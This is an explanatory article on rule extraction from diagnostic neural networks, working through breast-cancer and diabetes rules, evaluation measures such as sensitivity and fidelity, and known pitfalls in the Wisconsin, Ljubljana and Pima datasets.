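# Rule extraction from neural networks for medical diagnosis: what clinicians can check and the datasets used to test it

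## What it means to extract rules from a diagnostic network

Rule extraction is a family of methods that turn a trained neural network into if-then statements a person can read. In medical diagnosis, the network takes in measurements from a patient, such as laboratory values or a pathologist's scores, and outputs a class, such as malignant or benign. Each extracted rule maps conditions on those measurements to a class. For example, a simple rule might be "if the clump thickness score is at least 7, the lump is malignant." Medicine has been one of the main applications from the start, because doctors are accountable for the diagnoses they act on, and a class label alone doesn't include the reasons for a diagnosis.

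### How a network reaches a diagnosis

Take the Wisconsin breast cancer data, a public set of 699 cases in which each breast lump has nine scores, from 1 to 10, for the look of its cells under the microscope. A small network for these data has nine input units, one per score. Each input unit passes its value to every unit in a middle layer, the hidden layer, and each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that multiplies the value passing along it. A hidden unit adds up what arrives:

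net = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉ + θ

The x's are the scores, the w's are the weights, and θ is the unit's bias, a constant that makes a high value more or less likely whatever the scores are. The unit then maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1, commonly with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−net)), and passes the result on. The output unit does the same with the hidden units' values, and a cut-off, such as 0.5, converts the result into a class. Training sets the weights. It starts from random values, then repeatedly compares the output for each case with the recorded diagnosis and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

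With five hidden units, this network has 50 weights and 6 biases. Anyone can print out these 56 numbers, which determine its behaviour, but they don't explain its diagnoses. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) attributes this difficulty partly to the number of parameters, typically hundreds or thousands, and partly to the way measurements interact. Suppose one hidden unit responds when finding A or finding B is present, and another responds only when both are. If the output unit adds the first unit's response and subtracts the second's, the network calls a patient ill when exactly one finding is present. Every weight leading out of A is positive, yet A makes the diagnosis more likely in a patient without B and rules it out in a patient with B. A's weights alone don't reveal this. Hidden units in larger networks are also hard to interpret, because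 a medically meaningful concept may be spread across many units, and each unit may contribute to several concepts.

### What a rule offers instead

An extracted rule replaces the network's arithmetic with a statement about measurements. Craven illustrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. It has five yes-or-no features, no hidden units, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9, and it outputs "yes" when the total exceeds zero. If features 1 and 2 are present and feature 5 is absent, the total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. Features 3 and 4 are still unknown, but their weights are 4 and 0, so they cannot lower the total. The output is "yes" whatever their values, which makes "if 1 and 2 and not 5, then yes" a valid rule. The rule cannot be shortened. Without "not 5", for example, the total could fall to −3. The same reasoning yields two more rules, "1 and 2 and 3" and "1 and 3 and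 not 5". Together, the three rules match the network on all 32 possible inputs.

They also combine into one statement, that feature 1 must be present along with at least two of the conditions "2 present", "3 present" and "5 absent". The second half is an M-of-N rule, which fires (applies to a patient) when at least M of its N conditions hold. Many published diagnostic criteria have this form. It is compact, but Duch, Setiono and Żurada (2004) warn in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding* that the region an M-of-N rule covers may be hard to analyse; a 5-of-10 rule stands for 252 separate combinations of five conditions.

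A clinician can apply a rule to a chart without a computer, question whether a threshold is plausible, or compare the rule with the clinical protocol, the written decision rules that clinicians already follow for the condition. Duch and colleagues also argue that rules are safer. For a patient unlike any in the training data, a network's output may be quite unreasonable, and nobody can inspect its behaviour there in advance, whereas anyone can see what a rule's output will be.

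Extracted rules are useful only if their conditions mean something to the reader. Hayashi (2019), in *The Right Direction Needed to Develop White-Box Deep Learning*, cites rules that other researchers extracted from a network for classifying handwritten digits. Each rule had 784 conditions, one for every input to the network, so a reader could not interpret it. Rules extracted from the pixels of a medical scan have the same problem.

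### A breast cancer rule, worked through

Duch, Adamczak and Grąbczewski (2001) published a rule for the Wisconsin data that is short enough to audit completely. It classifies a lump as malignant if clump thickness is at least 7 or bare nuclei is at least 6. Clump thickness scores how far the cells pile up in layers, and bare nuclei scores how many nuclei have lost the material around them. The ELSE rule, which applies to every patient no other rule covers, classifies all other lumps as benign.

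The two conditions select 215 of the 241 malignant cases and 10 of the 458 benign ones, leaving 26 malignant and 448 benign cases unselected.

| | Recorded malignant | Recorded benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fires: malignant | 215 | 10 | 225 |
| ELSE rule: benign | 26 | 448 | 474 |
| Total | 241 | 458 | 699 |

A rule's coverage is the number or share of patients in the dataset who meet its conditions. This rule covers 225 of the 699 patients, or 32.2%. It is right for 215 of those 225, or 95.6%. That figure is easily confused with accuracy, which is the share of all patients whose recorded diagnosis the rules get right. Accuracy also counts the 448 patients correctly called benign, so it is (215 + 448)/699 = 663/699, or 94.9%.

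Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the rule classifies as ill, 215/241 = 89.2%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients (here, those with benign lumps) it classifies as healthy, 448/458 = 97.8%. The gap matters because the two kinds of error have very different consequences. The rule misses 26 cancers, so about one in 18 of the 474 lumps it classifies as benign is malignant. Accuracy hides this because benign cases outnumber malignant ones by nearly two to one. A rule that classified every lump as benign would be 65.5% accurate and find no cancers.

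The 95.6% also depends on this mix of patients, over a third of whom have cancer. If 100 of 10,000 patients had cancer, the rule, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag about 89 cancers and 216 benign lumps, so only 29% of the lumps it flagged would be cancerous.

The 94.9% also calls for caution because it is a reclassification accuracy, measured on the same patients used to make the rules. Thresholds of 7 and 6 suit these 699 cases but might suit new patients slightly less well. Cross-validation gives a fairer estimate by repeatedly testing rules on patients held out of training and averaging the results. In a common version, the researcher splits the patients into ten parts, makes the rules from nine, tests them on the tenth, and repeats until every part has served as the test. Cross-validation can also expose poor stability, which means that the rules change too much when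 the data sample or the network's random start changes. If a second run produced a threshold of 5 on some other score with the same accuracy, a clinician would have good reason to doubt that the threshold of 7 reflects anything biological.

Unlike these figures, fidelity involves the network. It is the share of patients for whom the rules and the network give the same answer. Accuracy does not determine it. The breast cancer rule is wrong about 36 of 699 patients, which gives it an accuracy of 94.9%. Suppose a network were wrong about 20 of the same patients. If the rule also erred on all 20, the two would differ on 16 patients, and fidelity would be 97.7%. If their errors did not overlap, they would differ on 56, and fidelity would be 92.0%.

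### From expert systems to a taxonomy

The idea grew out of frustration with expert systems, programs that reach conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. Gallant (1987) wrote in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* that collecting and debugging those rules was the hardest and most expensive part of building such a system. His system, MACIE, replaced the rules with a neural network trained on examples ("connectionist" was then the usual word for neural networks). MACIE still produced if-then rules to justify its conclusions, and Gallant remarked that this was amusing because the system contained no such rules.

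In one of his small examples, a program uses weights to choose among three conclusions when some findings are unknown. It picks the conclusion with the highest weighted sum. Finding 2 is present, and findings 1 and 3 are unknown. Conclusion 3 leads conclusion 2 by 7 points, and the unknown findings can change that difference by at most 2, so the program rules out conclusion 2. It then requests finding 3. If finding 3 is present, the program picks conclusion 1 whether or not finding 1 is present. This gives the rule "if findings 2 and 3 are present, conclude 1."

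Hayashi credits Gallant, as well as Saito and Nakano, with first raising the idea of rule extraction for medicine. Gallant's 1987 demonstration dealt with faults in an imaginary lemonade factory. Saito and Nakano (1988) trained a multilayer network on data from only 300 patients and found that it diagnosed almost as well as a conventional expert system. They then extracted symbolic knowledge from the network, compared it with doctors' knowledge, and proposed using extracted rules to confirm a diagnosis.

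Describing a whole network is much harder than justifying one conclusion. There are far too many possible rules to list them all and test each against the network, even counting only conjunctive rules, which join their conditions with "and". Each yes-or-no feature can appear in a rule as present, appear as absent, or not appear, so n features allow 3ⁿ rules. Ten features give 59,049 rules, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The nine Wisconsin scores allow even more, because a condition can be any of the 55 intervals on a ten-point scale, which gives 55⁹, or about 4.6 quadrillion, rules.

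Testing a single candidate can also be slow. With 20 features, a rule with three conditions has to hold for all 131,072 settings of the other 17. The shortcut in Craven's example is to assume the worst value for each unknown feature, which is easy only because that network has no hidden units. Limiting rules to three conditions would cut the candidates for 20 features to 9,921, but would miss every pattern that needs four or more.

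Most methods avoid the full search in one of two ways. Decompositional methods build rules from the network's weights and hidden units, typically by describing each unit in terms of the units that feed it and then chaining the descriptions together. Pedagogical methods learn rules from the network's outputs, without using its internal structure. They often produce a surrogate, which is a readable model, such as a decision tree, trained to imitate the network. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, which queries a network and grows a tree that approximates its outputs. Each path down the tree can be read as a rule.

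Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified the growing number of algorithms with a taxonomy known as ADT, after their initials. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe its five dimensions: the form of the rules; how far the method looks inside the network, with "eclectic" methods combining internal analysis with treating the network as a black box; whether the method works on networks of any design and training; the quality of the rules; and the computing effort. Quality includes accuracy, fidelity and "consistency", which El Mekkaoui and colleagues define as whether rules from different training sessions make consistent predictions. This is a weaker requirement than stability, because two very different sets of rules can classify the same patients alike.

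"Local" can mean different things in older and recent papers. Craven calls methods "global" when they relate inputs directly to outputs and "local" when they work unit by unit. Many recent authors use "local" for an explanation of one patient's result.

### Three purposes that need different tests

The taxonomy sorts methods by how they work and what they produce, but not by what the rules are for. Authors often fail to distinguish three purposes the rules can serve.

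Some researchers want to explain the network. Craven defines the task as producing a comprehensible description that closely approximates the network's predictive behaviour. The rules are then judged by their fidelity to the network, including its mistakes. If a network relies on a quirk of one hospital's records, a good explanation has to expose the quirk. Rules revised to diagnose as accurately as possible may well hide it.

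Others want to describe the data. Duch and colleagues argue that formulating understandable rules from data is different from building a predictive model. On this view, the network is a tool for finding informative measurements and good thresholds. The resulting rules should be short and stable, but it hardly matters whether they agree with the network. The breast cancer rule is most useful for this purpose, because a reader learns from it that two of the nine scores are enough to separate most malignant lumps from benign ones in this dataset.

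The remaining purpose is to replace the network, so that the rules themselves make the diagnosis. For this purpose, the most important fact about the rule is that it missed 26 cancers. Performance on new patients matters most, especially sensitivity, and fidelity to the network is useful only where the network was right.

Suppose the network calls a benign lump malignant and an extracted rule correctly calls it benign. The disagreement makes the rule a worse explanation of the network but a better replacement for it. High accuracy in the rules is therefore not enough to reassure a clinician who will be using the network. If a hospital keeps the network running and displays the rules beside its output, she also needs to know how often the two agree and for which patients they disagree.

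## The breast cancer datasets

An extracted rule's measured accuracy depends on the patients used to test it as well as the method that produced it. For breast cancer, researchers have relied heavily on three small public datasets. Wisconsin Original, the source of the two-condition rule on clump thickness and bare nuclei, contains an examiner's scores of cells seen under a microscope. Wisconsin Diagnostic contains computer measurements from images of such cells. The Ljubljana dataset describes patients who already had breast cancer, and rules tested on it predict whether the cancer came back.

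| | Wisconsin Original | Wisconsin Diagnostic | Ljubljana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 699 | 569 | 286 |
| Features | 9 scores from 1 to 10 | 30 image measurements | 9 clinical facts |
| Commoner class | 458 benign | 357 benign | 201 without recurrence |
| Rarer class | 241 malignant | 212 malignant | 85 with recurrence |
| Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | 65.5% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Missing values | 16 | none | 9 |

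### Telling the datasets apart

Papers and websites often mix these datasets up. *A fuzzy-genetic approach to breast cancer diagnosis* (Peña-Reyes and Sipper, 1999) uses the abbreviation WBCD for Wisconsin Original, while the review *Impact of Imaging Biomarkers and AI on Breast Cancer Management* uses it for Wisconsin Diagnostic. The description of *OpenML dataset with id 15* (2014), a copy of Wisconsin Original on a popular data-sharing site, wrongly says the features come from a digitised image. KEEL, another site that distributes the data, describes the patients as having had surgery for breast cancer, although about two-thirds of the samples are benign.

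The main archive, the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository, adds to the problem. Its download list for *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992) also includes the files for Wisconsin Diagnostic and for a third Wisconsin dataset, *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Prognostic)* (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1995), which is about recurrence, like the Ljubljana data. The quickest way to check which dataset a paper used is to look at the number of cases. A paper with 683 cases and nine features almost certainly used Wisconsin Original without its 16 incomplete cases.

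### Wisconsin Original: scores from an examiner

William Wolberg, a physician at the University of Wisconsin Hospitals in Madison, built the Wisconsin Breast Cancer Database from his own clinical cases. The samples arrived in eight batches between January 1989 and November 1991 (Wolberg, 1992). Wolberg's collaborator Olvi Mangasarian donated the data to the UCI repository in July 1992.

Each sample comes from a fine needle aspiration, in which a doctor draws cells from a breast lump through a thin needle. In a report on a related series of patients, Wolberg describes making several passes with the needle under suction, spreading a drop of the fluid between two glass slides, then fixing and staining it. An examiner scored the cells by eye. Wolberg and Mangasarian started with eleven characteristics and kept the nine that differed significantly between benign and malignant samples, so these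 features had already proved useful before anyone trained a network on them.

The names of the features can mislead, because a high score always points towards cancer. *Novel Mathematical Model of Breast Cancer Diagnostics Using an Associative Pattern Classification* describes 1 as closest to benign and 10 as the most anaplastic, meaning that the cells have lost the normal look of their tissue. A score of 10 for "bland chromatin" therefore means that the chromatin is not at all bland. The nine features have roughly the following meanings on this scale.

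| Feature | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Clump thickness | Cells lie in a thin layer | Cells pile up in several layers |
| Uniformity of cell size | Sizes are similar | Sizes vary widely |
| Uniformity of cell shape | Shapes are similar | Shapes vary widely |
| Marginal adhesion | Cells hold together | Cells have come apart |
| Single epithelial cell size | Lining cells are of normal size | Lining cells are enlarged |
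| Bare nuclei | Few nuclei lack surrounding material | Many nuclei lack it |
| Bland chromatin | Genetic material looks fine and even | Genetic material looks coarse |
| Normal nucleoli | The small bodies inside the nucleus are hard to see | They are large and prominent |
| Mitoses | Few cells are dividing | Many cells are dividing |

*Novel Mathematical Model* associates bare nuclei with benign tumours, yet in these data a high bare nuclei score is strong evidence of cancer. A pathologist who reads "bare nuclei at least 6, so malignant" might reasonably suspect that the rule is backwards. Wolberg's documentation gives only the feature's name and range, so we can't tell from it exactly what the examiner was counting.

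An examiner does the hardest perceptual work before a rule compares any score with a threshold. The examiner has to find the relevant cells on the slide, ignore blood and damaged cells, and score how abnormal the rest look. Each of the nine scores that the rule combines is already a judgement about malignancy, because the scale runs from benign to anaplastic. Examiners vary a great deal in how well they do this. *Fuzzy method for pre-diagnosis of breast cancer from the Fine Needle Aspirate* (Sizilio, Leite and colleagues, 2012) reports that visual reading detects anywhere from 65% to 98% of cancers. A rule can't detect a cancer if the examiner scored its cells as normal.

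The thresholds also depend on the examiner. Suppose a second pathologist tends to score clump thickness one point lower. A threshold of "at least 7" would then cover only lumps that the first pathologist would have scored 8 or more, and the rule would miss more cancers. Wisconsin Original has one set of scores per sample, so nobody can use it to estimate how often this would happen.

It is unclear what evidence the labels in Wisconsin Original are based on. Peña-Reyes and Sipper attribute the diagnoses to specialists, and the UCI documentation has no further detail. In the related series of 192 masses, Wolberg had histological confirmation (laboratory examination of the tissue) for all 63 cancers but for only 33 of the 129 benign masses. He counted the other 96 as benign because they had not changed in size or character over a year. If he did the same for Wisconsin Original, most of its benign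 labels are based on a year of observation, and a few slow-growing cancers could be among them, in which case a rule that correctly flagged one would be scored as wrong.

### How easy Wisconsin Original is

In a comparison from 2000, most methods scored between 94% and 97% on this dataset in cross-validation, a range of only 21 patients out of 699. With this many patients, an accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.6 percentage points, so a method that scores 96% may be no better than one that scores 95%. Testing both methods on the same patients reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but the result still depends on a few patients.

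Wolberg's documentation includes two early studies of the first 369 cases, about half the final dataset, with results already close to this level. In 1990, Wolberg and Mangasarian separated the classes with three pairs of parallel planes, fitted to 67% of the cases, and classified 95.9% of the rest correctly. In 1992, J. Zhang used the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the diagnosis of the most similar stored case. It was 93.7% accurate with 200 stored cases, and a version that stored about 23 typical cases reached 92.2%.

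A rule that uses a single score is almost as accurate. *Logical rules extracted from data* (Duch, 2010) gives one that classifies a lump as benign if uniformity of cell size is 1 or 2 and as malignant otherwise. It is right for 646 of the 699 cases, or 92.4%. It misses 12 cancers, compared with 26 for the two-condition rule, but raises 41 false alarms instead of 10. A clinician might well prefer it, even though its accuracy is 2.4 points lower.

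Duch reports a sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 84.8% for this rule, but according to his own table of results, these are the percentages of its benign and malignant classifications that are correct. Of the 429 lumps the rule classifies as benign, 417 are benign (97.2%). Of the 270 it classifies as malignant, 229 are malignant (84.8%). The rule correctly identifies 229 of the 241 malignant lumps, a sensitivity of 95.0%, and 417 of the 458 benign lumps, a specificity of 91.0%.

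Longer rule sets are more accurate on the data used to derive them. Duch lists five rules that make only seven errors on all 699 cases, a reclassification accuracy of 99.0%, though their class labels look reversed in print. He also lists rules that make no errors if they may leave 51 cases undecided. A few simple thresholds can therefore classify about 93% of the dataset perfectly, at least in hindsight, so comparisons between methods depend on the remaining 7%. The rules that Rudy Setiono extracted from networks trained on these data are also highly accurate, but for the same reason, this is weak evidence that his method would beat another on a harder problem.

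### Repeated profiles, dropped cases and selected patients

More than a third of the complete cases repeat the scores of another case. Campos, Zimek and colleagues (2016), in *Supplementary Material for On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, counted 234 duplicates, 231 of them benign. Their counts imply that the 683 complete cases contain only 449 distinct sets of scores, 213 benign and 236 malignant. Without the duplicates, most cases are malignant, and always answering "benign" would be right 47.4% of the time instead of 65.0%.

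These repeats may be different patients rather than mistakes, since most benign cells look unremarkable and score low on all nine features. But they make cross-validation easier, because when one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, a method can classify the second correctly by memorising the first. Suppose a method is right on 656 of the 683 complete cases, or 96.0%, and all 27 errors are on profiles that occur only once. Its accuracy on the 449 distinct profiles is then 94.0%. This second figure is more informative about whether the method has learned to generalise. If the repeats are separate patients, though, the 96.0% counts them properly, because a clinic would see such repeats too.

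Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the training process, and its effect varies widely. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measures how much leakage inflates AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, across 2,047 datasets. The inflation was under 0.005 for the mildest type and over 0.07 for memorisation at extreme settings. On Wisconsin Original it is probably well below 0.07, if only because scores without leakage are already so high that they have little room to rise.

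Dropping the incomplete cases has a smaller effect. All 16 lack a score for bare nuclei, and Campos and colleagues found that 14 are benign and two malignant. Removing them barely changes the mix of classes, but it can still change a result. The two-condition rule's accuracy on the remaining 683 cases could be anywhere from 94.7% to 96.5%, depending on how many of its 36 errors were among the 16. That difference is enough to move a method several places up a published ranking. A clinic also can't drop a patient because a score is missing, so it needs a rule that still works without the score or an instruction to repeat the test.

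Wolberg also revised the first batch after its initial use, replacing scores of 0, which are off the scale, in four cases and removing two cases. One of the removed cases had a benign label, a clump thickness of 7 and a bare nuclei score of 10. It was annotated "zero epithelial", which may mean that the sample had no usable lining cells. The two-condition rule would have classified it as malignant. Removing one such error raises the rule's accuracy by less than 0.2 points, but the cases people remove from a dataset are often unusual.

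The selection of patients matters more for clinical use. Everyone in the dataset had a breast lump that a doctor had decided to sample, so accuracy in this group is a poor guide to accuracy in routine screening, where most women have no lump. Even within Wolberg's practice, the share of malignant cases fell from 167 of 367 (45.5%) in the first batch to 74 of 332 (22.3%) in the later batches combined. If the two-condition rule had the same sensitivity and specificity throughout, about one in 12 of the lumps it classified as benign would be cancerous with the first mix of patients, and about one in 33 with the second. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the batches together and hides this change. Training on the first batch and testing on the later ones would be closer to hospital use, where a rule is applied to patients who arrive after it was developed.

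### Wisconsin Diagnostic: measurements from images

Wolberg and Mangasarian, working with Nick Street, later replaced the examiner's scores with computer measurements. Their second dataset, released in October 1995, has 569 samples, again from fine needle aspirations of breast masses. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) defines ten characteristics of the cell nuclei in each digitised image. Radius, for instance, is the average distance from the centre of a nucleus to its edge, and texture is the standard deviation of the grey levels inside it. Compactness is the perimeter squared, divided by the area, minus 1, and it rises as the outline departs from a circle. Concavity measures the depth of dents in the outline, and "concave points" counts them.

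The 30 features are the mean, standard error and "worst" value of each characteristic across the nuclei in the image. The worst value is the mean of the three largest measurements. It makes sense to a pathologist because a few very abnormal nuclei can matter more than the average nucleus.

These features are more objective than the 1-to-10 scores, but they cause a different problem for rule extraction. A round nucleus with radius r has a perimeter of 2πr and an area of πr², so the three measurements carry nearly the same information. One training run might produce a rule about the worst radius and the next a rule about the worst area, with almost identical accuracy. The rules would look unstable even though both identify large nuclei. A fair test of stability on this dataset has to treat such features as one group.

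The original system used only three features. Its designers chose them by testing every combination of one to four of the 30 features, with one to three separating planes. There are 31,930 such combinations of features, and the best of so many will look somewhat better on the patients used for the search than on new ones. However, Mangasarian, Street and Wolberg (1995), in *Breast Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis Via Linear Programming*, reported that the system was in use at the University of Wisconsin Hospitals and had made no errors on the patients who came after the 569.

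Computer classification was less accurate on difficult samples. In *Computer-derived nuclear features distinguish malignant from benign breast cytology*, Wolberg, Street and colleagues tested it on 57 aspirates that examiners elsewhere had called "suspicious", neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant. The computer classified 11 of them as suspicious too. It classified 39 of the other 46 correctly (84.8%), so it gave a correct and definite answer for 68% of the 57. A second opinion is most valuable for patients with samples like these, and accuracy on the full dataset is a poor guide to accuracy on such samples.

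### Ljubljana: whether the cancer returns

Two physicians, Matjaž Zwitter and Milan Soklič, supplied the third dataset from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana, then in Yugoslavia. The documentation, *Breast cancer data* (Zwitter and Soklic, 1988), is dated July 1988, but Michalski and colleagues had already used the data in 1986. All 286 patients had breast cancer and the label records whether it recurred, so a rule from this dataset can't diagnose the disease. The file has no follow-up times, so a reader can't tell an early recurrence from a late one.

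The nine features are age, menopausal status, tumour size, the number of lymph nodes containing cancer, whether the cancer had broken through a node's capsule, the tumour's grade from 1 to 3, which breast was affected, the part of the breast, and whether the patient had radiotherapy. Several are coarse. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer* lists age in ten-year bands and the number of nodes containing cancer in groups of three, starting with 0–2. It therefore doesn't distinguish a patient with no cancer in the nodes from one with two affected nodes, a difference an oncologist would want to know about.

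The best-known rule predicts recurrence if a patient has more than two involved nodes and a grade 3 tumour. Duch prints the first condition as "Involved Nodes > 0", but the dataset groups 0, 1 and 2 nodes together, so the zero presumably stands for that group. Weiss and Kapouleas found the rule with a method that searches directly for short, accurate rules. It was 77.4% accurate on the 70% of patients used for training and 77.1% accurate on the 30% used for testing.

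Always answering "no recurrence" is right for 70.3% of the patients. The rule's advantage of about seven points amounts to roughly 20 patients in the whole dataset, or six in a test group of about 86. The margin of error for a test group that small is about nine points either way, which is larger than the advantage. Some more elaborate methods did no better than always answering "no recurrence". Duch lists 66–72% for AQ15, the rule-learning program that Michalski and colleagues used, and 65–72% for another rule learner.

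The rule is at least medically plausible, since involved nodes and a high grade are both recognised signs of a worse outlook. Attempts to improve on it show that the data contain little else that predicts recurrence. Duch's own method extracted two rules from a network, with an overall accuracy of 78%. One requires the tumour to be in the left breast, and the other excludes patients in their fifties. A clinician would have good reason to doubt both conditions, and they add less than one percentage point to the accuracy. The dataset has nothing on hormone receptors or drug treatment, so no extraction method could find their influence on recurrence.

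### Current uses and larger collections

Researchers still use the Wisconsin Diagnostic dataset, increasingly for teaching and for checking methods under controlled conditions. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared seven kinds of classifier on it. The researchers chose every setting and threshold without access to the test patients' data. The best AUC was 0.995, and a simple linear model reached 0.994. Researchers can therefore use the dataset to show that a readable model is good enough for this task, but results this close to the maximum leave little room to show that a complicated model is better.

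The study is more useful for its comparison of thresholds. At a balanced setting, the linear model missed eight of the 212 cancers and raised three false alarms. When Li and colleagues set the threshold to favour sensitivity, the model missed only two cancers but raised 48 false alarms. They present the work as an internal benchmark from a single source and call for studies at several hospitals before any clinical use.

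Much larger breast datasets consist mainly of images. EMBED, from Emory University, includes mammograms from more than 100,000 patients. Rules about individual pixels are unreadable, so a person or another program would first have to turn each image into named findings, such as the shape of a mass or the sharpness of its edge. The small Wisconsin tables remain convenient for rule extraction largely because Wolberg and his colleagues already did that work.

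## The diabetes datasets

Researchers who test extracted rules on breast cancer data, including Hayashi, often use the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset as well. It covers 768 women aged 21 or over from an Indigenous community near Phoenix, Arizona. The US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK) collected the data, and Vincent Sigillito of Johns Hopkins University donated them to the UCI repository in May 1990.

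The original description, NIDDK's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, lists eight features and a label, which is positive for 268 women (34.9%) and negative for 500. The ranges and gaps below come mainly from the documentation of a cleaned copy, *Diabetes Prediction Dataset from the Pima Indian Tribe and the NIDDK*.

| Feature | Range of recorded values | Women without a value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pregnancies | 0–17 | 0 |
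| Glucose two hours after a sugary drink (mg/dl) | 44–199 | 5 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 24–122 | 35 |
| Skin-fold thickness at the back of the arm (mm) | 7–99 | 227 |
| Insulin two hours after the drink (μU/ml) | 14–846 | 374 |
| Body mass index (kg/m²) | 18.2–67.1 | 11 |
| Diabetes pedigree function | 0.078–2.42 | 0 |
| Age (years) | 21–81 | 0 |

The pedigree function is a score for diabetes among a woman's relatives, with more weight for closer relatives.

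### A forecast, not a diagnosis

The label records whether a woman developed diabetes within five years of the examination. Smith, Everhart and colleagues (1988) selected the 768 women to test whether ADAP, an early neural network, could forecast the disease. They took one examination per woman from a long-running study, and chose only examinations at which the glucose test did not show diabetes. They labelled a woman negative only if a test at least five years later still found no diabetes. They also left out examinations that came less than a year before a diagnosis, because those cases were easier to forecast.

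This selection removes the top of the glucose range. Under the World Health Organization criteria that the study used, a person had diabetes if glucose reached 200 mg/dl two hours after the drink, so the highest value in the dataset is 199. The textbook rule "if glucose is at least 200, diabetes" therefore has zero coverage here, although it would be nearly perfect in a dataset built for diagnosis. Glucose still helps predict diabetes, because a woman at 180 is more likely to develop it within five years than a woman at 90, but many women at 180 will not.

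Published accuracies on Pima are therefore far below the 94–97% that is usual on Wisconsin Original. In a table of results distributed with NIDDK's data, several methods score between 70% and 73% and the nearest-neighbour method scores 67.6%, while always answering "healthy" scores about 65%. Predicting diabetes is harder than recognising it, because some of what determines the outcome, such as a later pregnancy or a change of diet, had not yet happened when the study examined these women. The lower accuracies therefore don't show that networks are bad at recognising diabetes.

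The five-year limit also makes some errors look worse than they are. A woman who develops diabetes in the sixth year is labelled healthy, so a rule that flags her is counted as wrong.

Many users of the dataset mistake its label for a diagnosis rather than a forecast. KEEL, in its copy of NIDDK's *Pima Indians Diabetes data set*, describes the label as whether the person has diabetes. *SmartEdge* (2025), which presents a prediction system for hospitals, says the data is for diagnosing whether a patient is diabetic. A doctor who reads the rule "glucose above 151, so diabetes" as a diagnosis will reject it, since 151 is well below the diagnostic threshold of 200. But the rule is plausible as a forecast, because doctors already regard values from 140 to 199 as a warning sign, called impaired glucose tolerance.

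### One rule, worked through

That threshold comes from a rule that Duch and colleagues (2000) published for the dataset. The rule classifies a woman as healthy if her glucose is at most 151 and her body mass index is at most 47, and as diabetic otherwise.

| | Developed diabetes | Stayed healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSE rule: diabetes | 109 | 33 | 142 |
| Rule fires: healthy | 159 | 467 | 626 |
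| Total | 268 | 500 | 768 |

The rule's accuracy is (109 + 467)/768, or 75.0%, which is better than most of the methods in the table of results. This is about ten percentage points higher than classifying every woman as healthy, which would be right for 500 women, or 65.1%. But the rule classifies 159 of the 268 women who developed diabetes as healthy, so its sensitivity is 109/268 = 40.7%, while its specificity is 467/500 = 93.4%. A healthy classification gives a patient little reassurance, because one in four women classified as healthy developed diabetes, compared with about one in three in the whole dataset.

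Smith and colleagues' network and the rule have almost the same accuracy but make very different errors. Smith and colleagues trained their network, ADAP, on 576 of the women and tested it on the other 192. With a cut-off of 0.448 on the network's output, sensitivity and specificity were both 76%, so accuracy was also 76%, one point above the rule's. At those rates, the network would find about 204 future patients among all 768 women, compared with the rule's 109, and raise about 120 false alarms, compared with 33. If a false alarm leads only to dietary advice and another test next year, most clinicians would probably choose the network. However, the test group would have contained only about 67 women who developed diabetes, so the margin of error on the sensitivity is about ten points either way.

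The rule's 75.0% is a reclassification accuracy, measured on the same patients used to derive the rule. On this dataset, accuracy on new patients can be much lower. In the same table, CN2, a program that learns rules directly from data, was 99% accurate on its training patients and 71.1% accurate on new ones. The rule's accuracy should fall much less, because two thresholds can't fit the training patients nearly as closely as CN2's long rule lists can.

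Rules also differ in what they require a clinic to measure. *Cost-Sensitive Classification*, a 1995 study, prices the glucose test at $17.61 and the insulin test at $22.78, with delayed results for both, and every other feature at a nominal $1. The glucose test can diagnose existing diabetes by itself, so a clinic that has already paid for it can use the result in the forecast at almost no extra cost. For screening people who have not had the test, a slightly less accurate rule that uses age and body mass index might be more useful, but a table of accuracies doesn't show that advantage.

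### Zeros that stand for missing values

The file has a zero wherever a measurement is missing, although the original description gives the number of missing values as "None". Insulin is missing for 48.7% of the women, skin thickness for 29.6% and blood pressure for 4.6%, and a few values for body mass index and glucose are also missing. No living person has a blood pressure or body mass index of zero, but a woman can have had zero pregnancies, so a program can't treat every zero as a missing value.

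The error has lasted for decades. KEEL's description of NIDDK's *Pima Indians Diabetes data set* lists "No" under missing values, although the blood pressure range it gives starts at zero. The documentation for *PimaIndiansDiabetes*, a copy for the statistics language R, points out the mistake and offers a corrected version. Even so, *A Copula Based Supervised Filter for Feature Selection in Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025) reports no missing values in its copy, which is true only in that no cell is blank.

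The zeros make the averages for insulin and skin thickness too low. The original description lists average insulin as 79.8, but leaving out the 374 zeros raises it to about 155.5. Leaving out the zeros for skin thickness raises that average from 20.5 to about 29.1.

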